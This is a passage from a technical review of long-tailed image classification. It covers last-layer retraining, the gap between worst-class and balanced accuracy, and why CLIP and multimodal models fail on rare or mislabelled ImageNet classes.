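Retraining only the last layer also tests how much information about rare classes a network's features already contain. If accuracy rises while the features stay fixed, the old layer wasn't using them fully. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* runs this test on networks already trained with balanced softmax. It freezes the features and retrains the last layer with the same loss, but on batches with equal numbers of images from each selected class.

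The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds before and after retraining. CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT have a ratio of 100.

| Dataset | Head classes | Medium classes | Tail classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 88.8% to 87.3% | 72.0% to 74.1% | 64.3% to 70.2% | 75.7% to 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.9% to 57.2% | 40.4% to 41.0% | 19.9% to 25.1% | 40.7% to 41.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.6% to 54.5% | 51.4% to 48.5% | 38.2% to 45.1% | 51.0% to 49.4% |
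| Places-LT | 36.8% to 26.2% | 27.5% to 30.5% | 18.6% to 28.4% | 27.6% to 28.4% |

Tail accuracy rose with every seed on every dataset. Retraining took only 7 to 9% of the original training time on the two larger datasets. The paper argues that researchers should try retraining before crediting a more elaborate method with a gain on rare classes. That seems right, since any method that retrains part of a network on a more even mix of images might get some of its benefit from the retraining itself.

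However, the retraining may also correct for class size twice. Sampling the classes equally already removes the advantage of common classes, and the balanced-softmax offset then favours rare ones. If the last layer could learn the probabilities exactly, the result would be the best classifier for a reversed mix, in which each class's share is inversely proportional to its training share. This would explain why tail classes end up more accurate than head classes on Places-LT. A larger offset on the original scores might have had a similar effect without retraining, but the paper doesn't test that. The overall gain of about two points on CIFAR-10-LT is stronger evidence that retraining improved the boundary rather than just moving errors from one group to another.

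Retraining the last layer can underestimate how well the features separate the classes, because the new layer learns from the same few tail images as the old one. Five images of a class may be too few to find the right boundary, even if the features separate that class well from the others. Retraining the layer on many new images of each class would be a better test.

In the same paper, adding artificial examples near the boundary between each image's class and its strongest competitor lowered tail accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 25.1% to 20.7%. The strongest competitor of a tail image is often a head class, so the artificial examples lay close to head-class images and may have moved the tail classes' weight vectors in the wrong direction.

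These results show that much of the error on tail classes can come from the last layer. Because they are all averages over groups, they don't show whether retraining that layer greatly improves accuracy on the single worst class. The rise from zero to between 4% and 6% in Du and Wu's results suggests that retraining helps that class only a little when the starting network is weak.

### Different metrics, different winners

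The method with the best balanced accuracy can have one of the lowest worst-class accuracies. In Choi and Seo's CIFAR-100 experiment, LDAM has the highest balanced accuracy of the methods tested, at 53.8%, but its worst-class accuracy is 5.0%, lower than that of standard training. Logit adjustment is 3 points behind LDAM on balanced accuracy and almost 12 points ahead on the worst class. Both methods varied by less than 2 points between runs, so this reversal is unlikely to be noise. It doesn't always occur, however, and LDAM ranked first on both metrics in the CIFAR-10-LT experiment with a ratio of 10.

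Results for the geometric-mean loss also depend on the comparison. In Choi and Seo's tests, it gave a worst-class accuracy of 16.0% on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10, slightly below logit adjustment's 16.8%. On CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 100, it was ten points behind logit adjustment. Choi and Seo trained a whole network with the loss, whereas Du and Wu mainly used it to retrain the last layer of an already good network, so it may work better as an addition to other training methods than as a replacement for them.

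Some of these comparisons may favour the new method because of how the researchers tuned the alternatives. Choi and Seo gave logit adjustment and their own method the same offset strength, which they took from earlier work. Using the same strength is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show how well logit adjustment could do if tuned for the worst class. A stronger offset might raise worst-class accuracy and lower balanced accuracy somewhat, as the minimax method does. Zhu and colleagues report a search over four settings of CAR but no similar search for the methods they compare it with.

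A weak starting point can also make a gain look more useful than it is. The last-layer study's balanced-softmax network had an overall accuracy of 40.7% on CIFAR-100-LT before retraining, while the same paper lists a published result of 50.8% for that loss. The published network was trained differently, and a new last layer may improve a better-trained network less. Among the worst-class gains, Du and Wu's are easier to interpret in this respect because Du and Wu compare each network with a retrained version of itself and also test other losses for the retraining.

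## Do large pretrained models still have failing classes?

Large pretrained models still have failing classes, although some classes score near zero because their test labels are wrong or their names overlap with another class's. The smallest classes in the long-tail benchmarks have about five images each, whereas large pretrained models learn from hundreds of millions of web images. But web images also have a long tail, and the models tend to be less accurate on things that rarely appear in them.

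### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model, meaning that it processes both pictures and text. OpenAI trained two networks together on 400 million pictures with captions. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), the other does the same for a text, and training brought the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify an image $x$, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a night snake", and CLIP picks the closest one:

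$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\;\cos\bigl(f(x),\,t_k\bigr).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's vector, $t_k$ is the vector for the description of class $k$, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images of the classes.

Logit adjustment corrects for the class prior, so it needs each class's share of the training data. Nobody has these shares for CLIP, because its training captions don't come from a fixed list of classes and the data are private.

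Counting how often each class appears in the training data is hard, even when the data is public. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted how often the ImageNet classes appear in the captions of LAION, a public collection of web pictures. A sneaker may be called a running shoe, so they asked a language model for synonyms and searched for all of them. A caption with the word "tiger" may be about a tiger shark or Tiger Woods, so they used a second language model to remove irrelevant matches. The resulting counts had a long tail.

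Deliberately balancing the training data doesn't remove its long tail of rare concepts. The training set for MetaCLIP, a later model, included at most 20,000 pictures for each of 500,000 search phrases. Parashar and colleagues point out that the average phrase still had only about 1,200 pictures, and over half had fewer than 50.

### CLIP's worst classes in 2023

In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured CLIP's accuracy on each ImageNet class with a mid-sized image network, ViT-B/16, and a larger one, ViT-L/14. They also developed the CPE method.

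| Image network | Class description | Overall accuracy | Mean of the 10 worst classes | Mean of the 100 worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class name only | 64.06% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | "A photo of a" and the name | 66.75% | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Average of 80 wordings | 68.22% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPE | 67.66% | 5.2% | 24.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Class name only | 71.57% | 0.6% | 21.3% |
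| ViT-L/14 | Average of 80 wordings | 75.35% | 3.2% | 29.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | CPE | 74.99% | 5.2% | 30.3% |

With class names alone, the smaller network got every image wrong in ten classes. Using 80 wordings and the larger network raised overall accuracy by 11 points, but accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by only 3. Most weak classes did improve, since mean accuracy on the hundred worst rose by 15 points.

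Ten classes have 500 test images in total, so the ten-worst scores in the table correspond to between 0 and 26 correct answers. Each row also has its own ten worst classes, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

CPE relies on a measure of confusion that Shao and colleagues call the class-wise matching margin. Let $H_{ij}$ be the average cosine between images of class $i$ and the description of class $j$. The margin is

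$$\mathrm{CMM}_i=H_{ii}-\max_{j\neq i}H_{ij}.$$

If pictures of night snakes had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 with their own description and 0.30 with that of another snake (invented figures), the margin would be −0.02, and CLIP would probably misclassify most of them. CPE finds the 10% of classes with the lowest margins and prompts GPT-3, a language model, for visual details of each. It also gives more weight to wordings with better margins on the weakest classes, and drops the half with the lowest weights.

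Most of the method's gain comes from the extra descriptions. Without them, the smaller network's accuracy on the ten worst classes was 1.6%, hardly better than with the average of 80 wordings. The full method gains 2 points over the "a photo of a" wording, which amounts to ten more images classified correctly.

CPE needs no labelled images because it groups images by CLIP's own predictions. However, these groups are least reliable for the classes with the lowest accuracy. If CLIP never predicts a class, CPE has no images from which to compute that class's margin.

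Newer models of the same kind are more accurate on average. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet for SigLIP 2 and 77.0% for a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP that takes larger images.

### Does rarity on the web cause the failures?

Parashar and colleagues found that accuracy on an ImageNet class rises with the number of captions that mention it. CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake, one of the classes mentioned least often.

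*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 4,029 concepts and several pretraining collections, counting a picture only if both its caption and an image-tagging program indicated the concept. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 raises accuracy about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

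Pretraining data is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images for common concepts, which could produce the same trend. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model trained without the 50 million pictures (out of 200 million) most similar to the test sets, and the trend remained.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Common things may be easier to recognise or have clearer names. Rare animals are also difficult to label correctly, so some of the low accuracy on them may come from errors in the test set.

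*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it included rare concepts more often in pretraining. Its model did better on rare ImageNet classes than one trained on twice as many samples, and lost very little on common ones. These results are averages over groups of 40 classes, and even some common classes had low accuracy.

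Accuracy also depends on how often the class's name appears in captions. "ATM" appears about ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION's captions, and Parashar and colleagues raised accuracy on that class just by replacing "cash machine" with "ATM" in the description. The image network and the test pictures stayed the same, so at least part of the original failure came from the text.

There is similar evidence for multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in words. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on equal numbers of examples of each emotion. Both tended to score higher on emotions whose names are more common in books. Word frequency in books is only a rough stand-in for word frequency in the training data, which are not public. The commonly named emotions may also be easier to see.

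*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy depends on how often two concepts appear together in its pretraining data, even after allowing for how common each one is. A common object may therefore be harder to recognise when it is pictured with something it rarely appears with in that data.

### Wrong labels and overlapping names

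A model can score near zero on a class because the labels are ambiguous or wrong, even if it can recognise the class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, predicted "tiger cat" for only 6.9% of the training images with that label. It predicted "tabby cat" for 57.2% and "tiger" for 23.8%. ImageNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, which most people would also call a tabby, and many of the pictures in the class show tigers.

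ImageNet also has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers. OpenCLIP labelled 35.8% of the laptops as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. If either answer counts as correct, its accuracy on laptops is 80.4%.

If two classes look exactly alike, a classifier must give each label to the same share of images in both. Their accuracies then add up to at most 100%, so worst-class accuracy can't exceed 50%. A classifier that always picks one of the two labels scores 0% on the other class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) pointed out such pairs, including "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

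Overlapping class names do more harm when the training set is long-tailed. If 500 images were labeled "laptop" and 5 "notebook", the most accurate rule would label them all "laptop" and get every notebook wrong. ImageNet-LT inherits ImageNet's classes, so overlapping names may explain some of the 0% worst-class scores that Du and Wu found on it. Overlap may also explain why maillot is one of the three classes with the highest error in Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, since ImageNet has a second class for swimsuits.

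Some unrelated ImageNet classes share a name, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. If a user gives CLIP only the word "crane" for both, the two classes get the same score on every image. A program that breaks ties by always picking the first class then has 0% accuracy on the second.

Labels can also be wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

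Label errors are more common in some classes than in others. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" show polecats, so a perfect classifier would score 32% on that class. Volkov and colleagues (2025) found that SigLIP 2 scored 84% on it with the description "a origami polecat", although none of the pictures show origami. At least 52% of the images in the class must be other animals that SigLIP 2 called polecats. Anyone who chose descriptions by their accuracy on each class would have picked this one.

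### Newer models on four related animals

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested several recent models on images of polecats and three related animals. An expert had corrected the labels, so labelling errors can be separated from failures of recognition. The paper's percentages imply that the 159 images show 26 weasels, 40 minks, 28 polecats and 65 domestic ferrets.

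| Model | Type | Weasel | Mink | Polecat | Domestic ferret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal language model | 76.9% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal language model | 65.4% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 76.9% | 80.0% | 3.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 100.0% | 95.0% | 17.9% | 100.0% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | Matches images to text | 100.0% | 97.5% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
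| DINOv3 | Compares with labelled training images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 71.4% | 63.1% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.1% | 60.0% |

With the original labels, SigLIP 2 scored 34% on polecats and GPT-4o scored 10%. Correcting the labels raised SigLIP 2's score to 78.6%, so most of its apparent failure came from labeling errors. GPT-4o's score rose only to 17.9%, or 5 of 28 images. The 95% interval for its true accuracy is about 6% to 37%, so this is very likely a real weakness. GPT-4o made 25 errors on the 159 images, and 23 of them were on polecats.

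Polecats are the wild ancestors of ferrets and look very much like them. GPT-4o labeled every ferret correctly and probably mistook most of the polecats for ferrets, although the published figures don't show which wrong labels it gave. That would mean it failed to tell two similar animals apart, rather than failing to recognize anything in the picture.

Some of the zeros may come from the answer format. The multimodal models had to choose from a list of all 1,000 class names, and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. Across 625 ImageNet classes, LLaVA-OneVision gave such answers for 27% of images, GPT-4o for 5% and InternVL3.5 for 1%. The format is therefore a plausible explanation for LLaVA-OneVision's zeros but not for InternVL3.5's.

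EVA-02 is weak on a different class, ferrets. Its accuracy on them was 74% measured against the original labels and 60% against the corrected ones. The original labels are right for only 40 of the 65 ferrets, and EVA-02 is right for 39, so it may well have learned the labelling mistakes from its training data.

These four classes were chosen because they are hard to label, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 classes fail. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and for newer models the 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues gives averages over types of image, not a score for each class. With the corrected labels, overall accuracy was 77.6% for GPT-5.4, 77.0% for Qwen3-VL, 74.9% for Gemma 4, 89.0% for SigLIP 2 and 91.4% for EVA-02. GPT-5.4 got about 10,800 images wrong, as many as 215 whole classes of 50 images each. The errors are almost certainly spread over more classes than that, but the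 average can't rule out many failing classes.

The multimodal models' averages also depend on how the test turns their answers into labels. In this test, the models described the image freely and a text-matching program picked the nearest class name. In Kisel and colleagues' own 2026 tests, GPT-4o scored 70.9% with free descriptions and 76.4% when it was given the list of classes and the program handled only answers outside that list.

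Batching images of the same class together can inflate these models' measured per-class accuracy. Kisel and colleagues sent images in batches of ten, either mixed or all from one class. With single-class batches, accuracy on the original labels rose from 63.5% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 75.8% to 86.0% for GPT-4o, because the models tended to repeat a label within a batch. Sending one image per request avoids the problem.

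The weak classes of one type of model do not reliably predict those of another. Kisel and colleagues compared accuracy on each of 665 classes and found that the multimodal language models had a noticeably different pattern from the image encoders and the networks trained on ImageNet labels.

### Fine-tuning on long-tailed data

Specialised classes often require fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a team's own labelled images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that zero-shot CLIP could identify the kingdom of organisms in iNaturalist 2018 but was poor at identifying their species.

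Fine-tuning all of a pretrained model's parameters can lower its accuracy on tail classes. On ImageNet-LT, training only a new last layer on top of CLIP gave 73.5% overall accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave 72.9%. On Places-LT, the figures were 48.5% and 46.4%. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on head classes but lowered it on tail classes, even though the loss included logit adjustment.

Shi and colleagues explain this by what happens to the features. A large model can move the features of a tail class's few training images wherever the loss is lowest, but new images of the class don't all end up in the same place. Let $\zeta_j$ be the density of class $j$'s features among training images divided by their density among test images. The offset that the loss should add to the score of class $j$ is then

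$$\ln p_{\text{train}}(y=j)+\ln\zeta_j .$$

Logit adjustment includes only the first term, which is enough if $\zeta_j=1$. On ImageNet-LT, this condition nearly holds for the images, but it stops holding for the features once the model has fitted them to a tail class's few training images. This is overfitting described in terms of label shift, which is why knowing the class prior exactly doesn't fix the problem.

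When Shi and colleagues updated only a small, arbitrarily chosen share of a pretrained model's weights, accuracy on head classes matched that of full fine-tuning and accuracy on tail classes was higher. Shares between 0.1% and 2% worked well. Updating more of the weights tended to reduce accuracy, even after they searched for the best learning rate.

LIFT adds a small set of new parameters in a structured way, which worked better than choosing parameters arbitrarily. It also initializes each class's weight vector from CLIP's text embedding of the class description, so a class with five images doesn't start from scratch. The class scores are cosine similarities, so a short weight vector can't lower a tail class's score. These comparisons use overall accuracy and averages over head and tail classes, so the gain on the worst class could be much larger or smaller.

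To avoid long-tailed training data, Parashar and colleagues search LAION's captions for up to 500 pictures of each class. They train a last layer on these pictures, then add its weights to the weights from the text descriptions. The user doesn't need to supply labelled images, but a class that few captions mention will still have few pictures.
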